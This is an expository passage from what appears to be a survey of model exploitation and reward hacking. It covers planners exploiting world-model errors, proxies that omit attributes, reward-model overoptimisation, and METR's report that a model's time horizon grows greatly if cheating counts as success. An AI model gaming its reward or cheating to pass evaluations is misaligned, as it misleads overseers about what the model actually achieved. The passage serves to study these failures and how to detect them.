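With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the fishery manager who overestimated the growth rate ranks a quota of 125 kilotonnes above a quota of 100, although the quota of 100 actually yields the more valuable catch. At γ = 0.9, the quota of 125 is better both in the manager's model and in reality, so the same error in the growth rate no longer changes the order of the two policies.

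With two exceptions, the paper's main theorem guarantees that the model puts some pair of policies in the wrong order if the set of available policies includes at least one policy together with all slight variations on it. If a manager can open a second fishing season with probability 0.3 after a poor year, for instance, then 0.29 and 0.31 must also be available, and likewise for every other choice. The exceptions are when the model or reality gives every policy the same value, which the paper calls *trivial*, and when model and reality put all policies in the same order, which it calls *equivalent*. The theorem assumes finite numbers of states and actions.

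The proof uses the *gradients* of the real and predicted values. At any policy, each value's gradient is the direction in which small changes to the policy's probabilities raise that value fastest. If some direction raises the real value but lowers the predicted one, a small step forward along it and a small step back give two policies whose order by real value is the reverse of their order by predicted value.

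Whenever the real gradient and the model's gradient point in different directions, some small change raises the real value while lowering the predicted value. Suppose the manager can adjust two probabilities, a and b. In reality, raising a adds 1 unit of value per unit of probability and raising b adds nothing, so the real gradient is (1, 0). The model's gradient is (0.8, 0.6). If the manager raises a by 0.002 and lowers b by 0.006, the real value rises by 0.002, while the predicted value changes by 0.8 × 0.002 − 0.6 × 0.006 = −0.002. In general, scaling both gradients to length 1 and subtracting the model's from the real one gives a direction with this effect, even when the two are exactly opposed.

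The remaining possibility is that the gradients point the same way at every policy in the set. The value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in its probabilities, because it solves a system of linear equations whose coefficients are linear in those probabilities. If the gradients of two such functions point the same way throughout a small region, they do so everywhere. Any two policies with the same real value are connected by a continuous path of policies with that value, and because the gradients point the same way, the predicted value is also constant along the path. The predicted value therefore depends only on the real value and rises with it. This means that model and reality rank all policies in the same order, which is one of the two excluded cases.

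Gradients should rarely line up everywhere when the model has ordinary estimation errors. Considering only good policies does not help, because *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the theorem still applies to the set of all policies whose value is within any fixed distance of the best. The theorem also holds for policies that are almost deterministic. It applies to reward hacking too, since the proof compares two value functions regardless of why they differ.

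A short list of candidate policies is safer. If the real values of two candidates differ by more than 2B, a model error of at most B cannot reverse their order. But the paper gives no general condition that guarantees agreement on a finite list, and suggests that a simple one is unlikely to exist.

### How large the reversals can be

The theorem proves only that reversals exist, and the reversal in the example with a and b was worth a few thousandths of a unit. A planner that chose the wrong policy from such a pair would lose almost nothing. The paper acknowledges this objection and also defines a version with a tolerance. A model is *ε-exploitable* if the value of π exceeds that of π′ by more than ε in reality, while the value of π′ exceeds that of π by more than ε in the model. At γ = 0.95, the manager's pair of quotas meets this definition for any ε below 309 kilotonnes, which is the real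 difference in value between them and about three years of catch at the sustainable maximum.

Large reversals require large value errors. If both preferences exceed ε, then adding them gives

[P(π) − P̂(π)] + [P̂(π′) − P(π′)] > 2ε

Each bracket is a model error, so at least one of them exceeds ε. It follows that when the tight simulation lemma keeps every model error to ε or less, no reversal larger than ε is possible. Setting the tight bound equal to ε and solving the quadratic for H gives the *safe horizon*, the longest effective horizon with this guarantee:

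H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2

Rewards again lie between 0 and 1, and the model's rewards are exact. With a tolerance ε of 1, the maximum reward for one step, and an error δ of 0.01, the safe horizon is [2 + √400]/2 = 11 steps. With an error of 0.0001, it is [2 + √40,000]/2 = 101 steps. Making the model 100 times more accurate therefore extends the horizon only about ninefold. A simpler and slightly stricter rule, H < √(ε/δ), gives limits of 10 and 100 steps.

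This relation between accuracy and horizon assumes that the tolerance stays fixed. A loss of 1 is 9% of the largest possible value at a horizon of 11, but only 1% at a horizon of 101. If the planner instead accepts reversals worth 10% of the largest possible value at any horizon, the same bound gives H = 1 + 1/(9δ). This is about 12 steps for an error of 0.01 and about 1,112 for an error of 0.0001, so the horizon grows roughly in inverse proportion to the error.

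The formula cannot be improved without further assumptions. Suppose two fishing methods yield the same catch, but one has a 1% chance each year of destroying the stock, and the model assigns that risk to the other method. At an effective horizon of 11 years, the safe method is worth exactly one year's catch more than the risky one, but the model values the risky method more highly by the same amount. At 20 years, both differences are 3.2 years' catch.

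Most wrong models do less damage than the worst case allows. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* works through examples with three states and a horizon of 10, where no policy can be worth more than 10 and the policies differ only in a single probability. One model has an error of 0.14, which allows reversals of up to 5.58, but it ranks all these policies correctly. A search through random models found two more examples. The first has an error of 0.81, and its largest reversal is 0.66 against a limit of 8.79. The second has a smaller error, 0.64, but its largest reversal is 4.35 against a limit of 8.52. The less accurate model does less harm here, so accuracy alone does not determine how much a planner will lose.

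The safe horizon is also hard to use outside small problems. One badly modelled action in one state is enough to make δ large. Total variation ignores how close a wrong prediction is. After five years, the fishery manager's prediction of the stock is only 48 kilotonnes out. But the model and the real fishery are both deterministic, so each assigns probability 1 to a single number, and any difference between those numbers, even one fish, makes δ equal to 1. The safe horizon then falls to 1 + ε, or two steps with a tolerance of 1. Lobel and Parr mention related work that instead assumes that similar states have similar successors, which suits physical quantities better.

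The theorems do not show whether the tiny reversals matter in practice, which depends on how often large reversals occur and whether a planner's search finds them.

### What happened when planners searched longer

Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* for world models that predict camera images. Such a model converts an image into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how that state will change. The planner receives an image of the target and looks for actions with a low *predicted cost*, which is the distance between the predicted final state and the target image's latent state. The *true cost* is the same distance measured for the image that results from running those actions in a simulator. Both costs use the same proxy, so any difference between them is model error.

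The main tests used two world models that other researchers had released. DINO-WM was used for Wall, a task where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. LeWM was used for TwoRoom, which is similar, and Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. Wall had 148 problems and the other tasks had 200 each, with each problem consisting of a start and a target.

The planner was the cross-entropy method (CEM), a standard search procedure. It draws 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30, and repeats this for 30 iterations. Its plan is the average of the final distribution. Tian and colleagues ran the plan in the simulator after every iteration to see how each extra round of search affected it.

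On Wall, CEM's success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout, while the true cost rose after iteration 11. The success rate declined much less on the other tasks, from a peak of 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom. These net changes understate the losses, because CEM solved new problems while it lost old ones. Its final plan failed on 64 of the 122 Wall problems it had solved at some iteration, compared with 25 of 152 on Cube and 12 of 165 on TwoRoom.

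These are the reversals described in the definition of model exploitation. In all 61 of the lost Wall problems where a comparison was possible, and in all 21 on Cube, the search replaced a working plan with a failing one that had a lower predicted cost.

Tian and colleagues also measured how much of a predicted advantage was real by comparing 50 candidate plans from the same iteration on Wall. At iteration 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At iteration 20 only 44% did, and the rest was model error. This share has the same role as the shrinkage factor k in the correction for the optimiser's curse. A statistician would usually treat k as fixed, but here it fell as the search went on, so a correction fitted to early candidates would have been too weak for later ones.

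The researchers then tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. They added a third world model, JEPA-WM, and a second planner, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which weights action sequences by how well the model rates them. In seven of the thirteen, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved:

| Task | Planner and world model | Share lost | Problems lost, out of those solved at some iteration |
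|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |

The other six lost between 0% and 8%. Two of them, both with DINO-WM and CEM, lost none of about 50 problems each.

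The heavy losses on Wall came from an error in the released training data, where each unit of action moves the agent two units in the images but only one unit in the recorded positions. A model trained on both underestimates by half how far an action changes the position, and the search exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. Ordinary testing had not revealed the mistake because the model's error on held-out data looked normal. After the researchers retrained the DINO-WM model on corrected positions, CEM's success rate on Wall rose from 0.39 to 0.82 and the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 5%.

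Four of the seven bad results come from Wall, so they may be due as much to one faulty dataset as to a general weakness of world models. The losses on Cube and Reacher, a task of controlling an arm through the forces at its joints, have no such explanation so far. The study is a preprint, and all its tasks are simulated.

### Detecting the bad plans, and a repair

One remedy is to reject plans that look suspicious. Tian and colleagues tested whether several scores could do this on problems that CEM had already solved at an earlier iteration, by separating plans that still worked from plans that no longer did. They measured each score by the probability that it rates a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random working one. This probability is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

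| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action in the plan | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the range of the training data | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The scores based on predictions fail because the search has already optimised those predictions. Every surviving plan, good or bad, has a predicted ending that is close to the target and looks like a normal training image. Actions are slightly more informative on Wall, where many failing plans contain oversized actions. But limiting actions to the range of the training data only reduced the share of lost problems on Wall from 52% to 37%. On Cube, where just 3% of actions fell outside that range, the share stayed at 16%. The bad plans on Cube mostly combined ordinary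 actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

The repair that worked, which Tian and colleagues call the *round-trip check*, tests whether a plan's actions are consistent with its predicted states. They trained a small network on real data to infer the actions that led from one state to the next. During planning, the network infers actions from the predicted states, and the planner adds a penalty to the predicted cost based on how far these differ from the actions in the plan.

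Each predicted step covers five actions, and many different sets of five lead to the same place, so the network recovers only their sum. On TwoRoom it predicted the sums almost perfectly, while a network that tried to recover the individual actions did no better than guessing their average. A planner that penalised mismatches in individual actions reached a success rate of 0.64 on Wall. Penalising mismatches in sums instead raised the success rate after all 30 iterations from 0.39 to 0.76 on Wall and from 0.64 to 0.79 on Cube, without retraining the world model. On Wall, the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 10%. The check added 0.2% to 3.1% to planning time.

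Simpler alternatives did worse on Wall. Stopping the search at its best iteration gave 0.56, tripling the number of candidates gave 0.45, and penalising disagreement between several models gave 0.61. With the check, about 80% of a predicted advantage was still real at iteration 20, so the planner could keep searching without mostly selecting errors.

The check improved results in all seven settings with heavy losses, though on Reacher only from 0.37 to 0.41, probably because forces at the joints don't simply add up. It lowered the success rate in five of the other six settings, including a drop from 0.67 to 0.52 for JEPA-WM on a pushing task. A penalty that corrects a planner's mistakes can evidently also steer it away from good plans when it makes few mistakes. Tian and colleagues therefore suggest first measuring the losses on about 50 separate problems, and using the check only where the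 losses are large.

Many planners also replan after carrying out part of a plan, which gives them a chance to recover from errors. On Wall, the released procedure allows replanning and stops each search after 10 iterations, just before the decline begins. With this procedure, CEM solved 88% of the problems by its second plan without the check and 89% with it, so testing only this way would not have revealed the problem. Replanning helped less on Cube, where the check still raised success from 70% to 81%.

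### Evidence of little exploitation

In other experiments, planners and learning programs hardly exploited errors in their models. The best-known of these experiments are by Janner and colleagues. Their method, model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), trains a policy partly on imagined experience. Earlier methods often imagined long sequences from the start of a task. MBPO starts from states the program has actually visited and imagines only a few steps from each, so errors have little time to build up. In the bound for this method, the part due to model error is 2kHm, where k is the number of imagined steps and m is now the model's error under the new policy. With an error of 0.01 and a horizon H of 100, that part is 2 for single steps and 30 for 15 steps, compared with about 198 for full-length sequences.

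"When to Trust Your Model: Model-Based Policy Optimization" (MBPO) compared training on different lengths of model-predicted sequences in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The best results came from increasing the length from 1 to 15 steps during training, and a fixed length of 1 kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough to simulate 200 steps, but training on sequences that long gave worse policies, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning. With short sequences, MBPO needed 300,000 steps of real experience on a four-legged robot to match what a leading method without a model achieved in 3 million.

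Janner and colleagues then checked directly whether the trained policy exploited errors in the model. On Hopper, the policy's returns in the model correlated closely with its returns in the real environment. Across their tasks, the model tended to underestimate real returns. If the policy had been exploiting the model, its real returns would have been lower than predicted.

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reports a similar result for a newer kind of planner. The planner uses a learned policy to propose five action sequences and improves each with one gradient step through the world model. It carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. On a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, predicted returns were close to actual returns. Spieler and Behnke suggest that the short prediction horizon and constant replanning explain this. They compared the returns on only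 this one task, with three training runs and ten episodes for each. In other tests, longer horizons or more gradient steps sometimes made performance worse, which they think may be due to errors in the model.

Short predictions do not always prevent exploitation. In the round-trip study, it occurred on Wall and Cube even though plans were only five predicted steps long, shorter than many of MBPO's sequences and the 15 steps in Spieler and Behnke's pendulum test. The amount of search differed far more. CEM makes 300 × 30 × 5 = 45,000 predictions to produce one plan, while Spieler and Behnke's planner makes 5 × 1 × 15 = 75 and stays close to a policy that already works. These counts are not a fair measure of optimisation pressure, because a gradient step achieves more than a random draw, but the difference is large. MBPO also keeps retraining its model on experience from its latest policy,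 which gives errors less time to persist.

The studies also measured different things. Janner et al. and Spieler and Behnke compared the predicted and real returns of their final policies. A close match means the model error is small for those policies, but the planner could still have missed a better policy whose return the model underestimated. Tian et al. compared each final plan with earlier plans from the same search, a more direct test for reversals. Nobody seems to have run that test on MBPO or Dream-MPC.

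## What happens when the proxy leaves out something that matters

Suppose a fishery manager knows the fish stock's dynamics exactly and holds the stock at the size where it grows by 100 kilotonnes a year. The fleet can catch all of this growth or leave part of it for the seabirds that eat the same fish. The local community wants both fish and birds, but the manager's proxy counts only the catch. The model error is zero, so everything that goes wrong comes from the proxy gap.

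Let c be the yearly catch and w the weight of fish left for the birds, with c + w at most 100. Let the value to the community be ln c + ln w, so that halving either quantity always does the same harm.

| Catch (the proxy) | Left for seabirds | Value by the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| 99.999 | 0.001 | −2.30 |

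Raising the catch from 20 to 50 kilotonnes benefits the community and increases the proxy. Past 50, the community gains more from leaving an extra kilotonne in the sea than from landing it, but the proxy still rises with every kilotonne landed. The manager therefore keeps raising the catch until nothing is left for the birds. The last step in the table adds only 0.1% to the catch, yet it harms the community more than the whole move from 50 to 99.

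### The omitted-attribute theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) extends this reasoning to any number of attributes. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute a person cares about. Each attribute has a minimum value, and the person's goal U rises with each of them. A state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0. The function C also rises with each attribute, so the attributes compete for one shared resource. The person gives a machine a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes (J < L), and the machine gradually changes the world to raise that proxy.

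If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so it would not have settled there. Adding attributes to the proxy protects only the ones added.

An attribute at its floor may be harmless, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out. They also prove a stronger result, that the goal eventually falls below any level one cares to name. It depends on these assumptions:

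- The goal, the proxy and C are continuous, and each rises strictly with every attribute it covers. Giving up some of any omitted attribute therefore always frees resources for the proxy.
- For any level u, the feasible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Pushing any attribute far enough, up or down, makes the state either impossible or worth less than u.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.
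- The machine pursues one fixed proxy all the way to its highest possible value, or without end if it has none.

The seabird example meets these conditions if we treat ln c and ln w as the attributes, because ln w has no lower bound. Small changes to the example remove the unlimited loss. If the value to the community were √c + √w, the birds would still end up with nothing, but the value would rise from 13.4 to 14.1 and then fall only to 10. If it were c + w, the community would lose nothing by landing the birds' fish. The size of the loss depends on how badly people need the last units of whatever the proxy omits.

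Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a simpler test that guarantees the bounded-set condition. The goal and the resource cost must each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and the marginal cost of each attribute must stay above some positive minimum. As an attribute grows, the goal value gained per unit of resource must never rise and must tend to zero. These are the economic ideas of diminishing returns and rising opportunity cost.

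Their illustration is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The goal is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. If the system starts with these two at 1 and the others at 7, the goal begins at 16, rises to 20 when all four equal 5, and falls to 14.1 when the omitted two reach zero. The loss is limited because a negative attribute also has a positive square, so pushing diversity below zero would free no resources for revenue or engagement.

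The theorem does not specify when the decline happens. In the seabird table, a manager who stopped at any catch between 20 and 80 would have left the community better off than at the start. If the machine could hold every omitted attribute constant, each gain in the proxy would also be a gain in the goal, but attributes that nobody has listed are hard to protect.

Economists have studied this problem in employment contracts, where paying workers for the measurable part of a job leads them to put less effort into the rest. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) links the design of AI objectives to this principal–agent literature.

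### When a proxy can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask which proxies would be safe however a search moved between policies. They call a proxy and a goal *hackable* if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

P(π) > P(π′) but G(π) < G(π′)

If no such pair exists, the two are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy can never lower the goal.

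Their main theorem is that if the available policies include some policy and all slight variations on it, an unhackable proxy must rank all the policies exactly as the goal does, unless the proxy or the goal is trivial. The later theorem on exploitable dynamics models has the same form, with a wrong model in place of a wrong reward.

Skalse and colleagues also give a shorter argument that applies when a policy can choose at random between two ways of acting and then stick to its choice. Suppose that the proxy and the goal agree on the best policy and on the worst one. (If they share no best policy, the best by one and the best by the other form a reversed pair.) Suppose also that some policy lies 70% of the way from worst to best by the goal, but only 50% of the way by the proxy. A mixture that follows the best policy with probability 0.6 and the worst with probability 0.4 lies at 60% by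 both measures, so it is better than that policy by the proxy and worse by the goal. Such reversals can be avoided only if every policy lies at the same percentage by both measures, which means that both put all policies in the same order.

When there are only a few policies to choose from, a proxy can safely leave things out. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because ignoring the kitchen can turn one of the owner's preferences into a tie but never reverse it. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, which the owner values more.

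The safe proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, is worth 0.5 by both measures. Always cleaning only the kitchen is worth 0 by the proxy and 1 by the goal, so the proxy and the goal now rank these two policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any goal and any finite list of policies, there is a non-trivial unhackable proxy that doesn't simply copy the goal's ranking. The proof doesn't help a designer find such a proxy if they cannot write down the goal.

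Like the theorem on dynamics models, this one can't be used to estimate likely harm, since a single reversed pair counts however small the difference. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies that are excellent by the goal and poor by the proxy. They note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, and missing that policy is no reason to distrust the proxy.

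They nonetheless conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". That follows only if "safely" means with a guarantee against any reversal. They also observe that developers, with some care, had so far usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

### Policies as points in a polytope

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how optimising a proxy can help at first and then do harm, even when the proxy is fixed and the dynamics are known. They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the sum of these discounted counts, each multiplied by the reward for its state-action pair, so value is a linear function of the occupancy measure.

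When there are finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces and corners, usually in many dimensions. The corners correspond to policies that never act at random. The proxy and the goal each correspond to a direction in this space, and the angle between them measures how much they disagree. When the angle is zero, they rank all policies identically.

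Suppose the manager makes a single decision each season, which is whether to open the northern fishing ground, open the southern one or keep both closed. The manager chooses at random with fixed probabilities. These options score 2, 1 and 0 under the proxy, but 1, 2 and 0 under the goal, because the northern ground is full of young fish. Each policy is a set of probabilities for the three options, so the possible policies form a triangle with one option at each corner.

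| Stage | North | South | Closed | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reaches the edge | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Proxy's maximum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

*Steepest ascent* moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. The three probabilities must add up to 1, so at the start the fastest gain comes from moving probability from "closed" to "north", which is the direction (1, 0, −1). The goal improves fastest in the direction (0, 1, −1). The angle between these directions is 60 degrees, which is less than 90, so the goal rises too.

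At the edge of the triangle, the probability of closing has reached zero. The proxy can now rise only if the manager opens the northern ground instead of the southern one, which is the direction (1, −1, 0). This direction is at 120 degrees to the goal's, so the goal falls. The proxy and the goal are the same as before, but the changes that raised both have run out.

A change of direction does not always do harm. If the community preferred the northern ground to the southern ground, the goal would keep rising along the edge. Between changes of direction, the path is straight and the goal is linear, so the goal can only switch from rising to falling at a boundary. Larger problems have many boundaries, and the goal could start to fall at any of them.

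The risk tends to grow as optimisation continues. Karwowski and colleagues show that the proxy gained per unit of distance never increases from one segment of the path to the next. In the triangle, it halves when the path reaches the edge. The further the path turns from the proxy's own direction, the more it can move against the goal. They use this rate of gain to decide when to stop optimising (see "Limiting how hard the proxy is optimised").

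### How often the goal falls

Karwowski and colleagues also estimated how common such drops are. They built four kinds of small environment: grids with sides of 2 to 14 squares, grids with a cliff to avoid, branching trees, and environments with random dynamics and up to 512 states. They varied the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.99 and the share of rewards set to zero from 10% to 90%.

Each environment had two randomly drawn reward functions. One was the goal, and ten blends of the two served as proxies, ranging from close to the goal to essentially unrelated to it. Policies were computed at 27 levels of optimisation pressure, set by varying the strength of a penalty or of random noise in the policy. A case counted as a drop if the goal value was lower at full pressure than at some weaker pressure.

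They found a drop in 19.3% of 30,400 data points, or about 5,900. Agents with short horizons suffered less severe drops.

This percentage is specific to the sample, since a different mix of grids and trees, or a series of blends that stayed closer to the goal, would have given a different figure. The count also includes drops of any size. Still, random rewards in ordinary test problems produced thousands of drops, so drops do not require a contrived environment or malicious design.

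Real proxies differ from random ones in ways that could make drops in the goal either more or less frequent. Designers pick measures that track the goal in familiar situations and revise those that fail early tests, which should make drops rarer. However, the remaining errors will tend to be in situations that nobody tested. Real proxies also often omit whole attributes that compete for resources with the measured ones, and under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumptions, the goal then always falls eventually.

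Readers of the blog post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces the paper of the same name, raised a related objection. The angle between two rewards gives equal weight to every state and action, including those that a sensible policy would almost never reach. Two rewards can therefore agree closely on everything people actually do and still be far apart by this measure. One of the researchers accepted the point and added that many familiar failures of proxies are of this kind. Another reader doubted that training a language model resembles steepest ascent through a polytope. If it doesn't, little about such systems can be inferred from the 19.3% figure.

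### Reward models for language models

No formula captures what makes an answer good, so developers of language models often learn a proxy from human judgements. They ask people to choose between pairs of answers and use the choices to train a *reward model*, a network that scores answers to predict which one a person would prefer. They then optimise the language model for this score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a model can be optimised against a proxy reward before its answers get worse. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the *gold* reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels.

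They applied optimisation pressure in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both methods they measured how far the policy had moved from the original one by the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the answers that the new policy gives. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold reward R:

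best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the proxy stops being a good guide. By the first formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. At 60,000 answers, d is 3.16 and the gold reward falls to 1.16, even though the answer picked from 60,000 scores higher on the proxy than the one picked from 1,400.

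Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked higher and later. More labels also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.

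Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after extra length stops helping. Independent errors with light tails could not cause a decline, for the reasons given in "Why the best-looking option is usually overestimated".

The "true" reward in these curves was itself a model. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, because the experiment captures the difference between the proxy and the labels but not the difference between the labels and what people want. The curves also would not have shown any errors the two models shared.

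Later work has the same limitation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. The study measured performance by how often GPT-4 preferred the new answers, rather than by human judgement.

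### Measurements from 2026

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how much the peak gold reward rises with more comparisons. The 2022 experiments had not produced a clear formula for this. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then applied each one to 128 new prompts with 8,192 candidate answers per prompt and recorded the highest gold reward reached at any level of optimisation pressure.

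The peak grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. This curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation, while a straight line explained 48% to 57%. For the smallest proxy, a curve in ln M fit the data about as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

A simple theory predicts this growth. Suppose that the gold rewards of possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and that a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. If K is the largest permitted KL divergence, then

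expected gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K imposes a limit because a policy that stays close to the original cannot concentrate on the best answers. M imposes a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others, and the best of N normal draws averages only about σ√(2 ln N).

With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and no limit on K, the ceiling is 2.3 for 600 comparisons and 4.2 for 300,000. Doubling the ceiling from 4.2 would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons.

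Aouad and colleagues construct cases that come near this ceiling. In these cases, the proxy is the best possible estimate given the comparisons, so optimising it harder never lowers the expected gold reward. The theory therefore explains why gains run out, but not why answers get worse in practice.

Finding the peak in the experiment also required the gold reward, which a developer doesn't have. The researchers only selected or reweighted existing answers. They leave training a language model on the proxy, and tests on human preferences, to future work.

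METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered a different kind of proxy problem in June 2026. It reports a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR obtained 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR says these figures are not robust.

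The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 23 only because they count different attempts as successes. A score that records only whether an attempt passed doesn't distinguish cheating from an honest solution. The comparison doesn't show how the gap grows with optimisation pressure, because it covers one model at one point. It also doesn't show how often the model cheated, because reclassifying a few attempts at the longest tasks could change the estimate a lot.

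### Can a proxy be made accurate enough?

The case for optimism is that the bound given earlier for model error also applies to the gap between the proxy and the goal. If the proxy is within ε of the goal for every policy, the policy that maximises the proxy is at most 2ε worse than the best one. On this view, a designer should keep improving the proxy until ε is small enough.

A commenter on the blog post about polytopes states this bound and then argues that it misses the point, because in the well-known failures the proxy was not even roughly right once people began to optimise it. Soviet factories got credit for the number of nails they made, so they made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The number of nails may have tracked usefulness well while factories made ordinary nails, so studying ordinary nails would not have revealed the problem. The main question is therefore whether a proxy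 can stay accurate in situations that arise only through optimisation.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that reward hacking is the "inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". They reason that any score simplifies a rich set of human aims, so very different behaviours receive the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one may both earn full marks. Strong optimisation pressure will then lead a capable model to the behaviour that is easier to produce.

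Compression alone doesn't prove this. The cleaning proxy that ignored the kitchen also lost information, and it was harmless over a short list of policies. Wang and colleagues' argument also requires that easy shortcuts exist and that the search will reach them. Both claims are plausible for large language models, but they depend on the particular system and don't follow from compression. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a formal argument that also supports their view. As Aouad and colleagues summarise it, an agent that optimises over a large enough set of outcomes will very probably end in catastrophe.

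A more hopeful line of work sets a lower standard for proxies. Laidlaw and colleagues start from a reference policy and a proxy that correlates with the goal under that policy. They count the proxy as hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse on the goal than the reference policy. The seabird manager's proxy fails even this test, because a catch of 100 is worse for the community than the original 20. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which discusses this definition, proves that a proxy repaired with feedback passes under the paper's assumptions. Maximising the repaired proxy is then guaranteed to do no worse on the goal than the reference policy, but the result may still be far from the best available.

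Collecting fresh judgements as the policy changes should help too. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd ln k to the gold reward. With the invented coefficients above and d = 10, four rounds would raise the gold reward from 5.4 to 8.2. Gao and colleagues did not test this calculation, which assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that distances add up across rounds.

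In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) presents an economic model in which training on human feedback raises welfare when the objective is stable and matches true quality, but can amplify the error when the learned reward is misaligned.

Experiments with reward models partly support the optimists, since larger proxies and more comparisons do raise the peak score, though only slowly. But in those experiments the proxy learned from the same gold model that later judged the result, so anything the gold model ignored could not lower the score. The curves therefore measure how well a proxy can learn a known standard, not the harm from an attribute that the standard itself leaves out, such as whether a model cheated to pass.

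## When the proxy and the model are both wrong

Suppose the fishery manager must choose among three plans. Plans A and B use ordinary nets. Plan C drags heavy gear along the seabed, which catches far more fish but wrecks the spawning grounds. The manager's dynamics model badly underestimates how much the heavy gear would catch.

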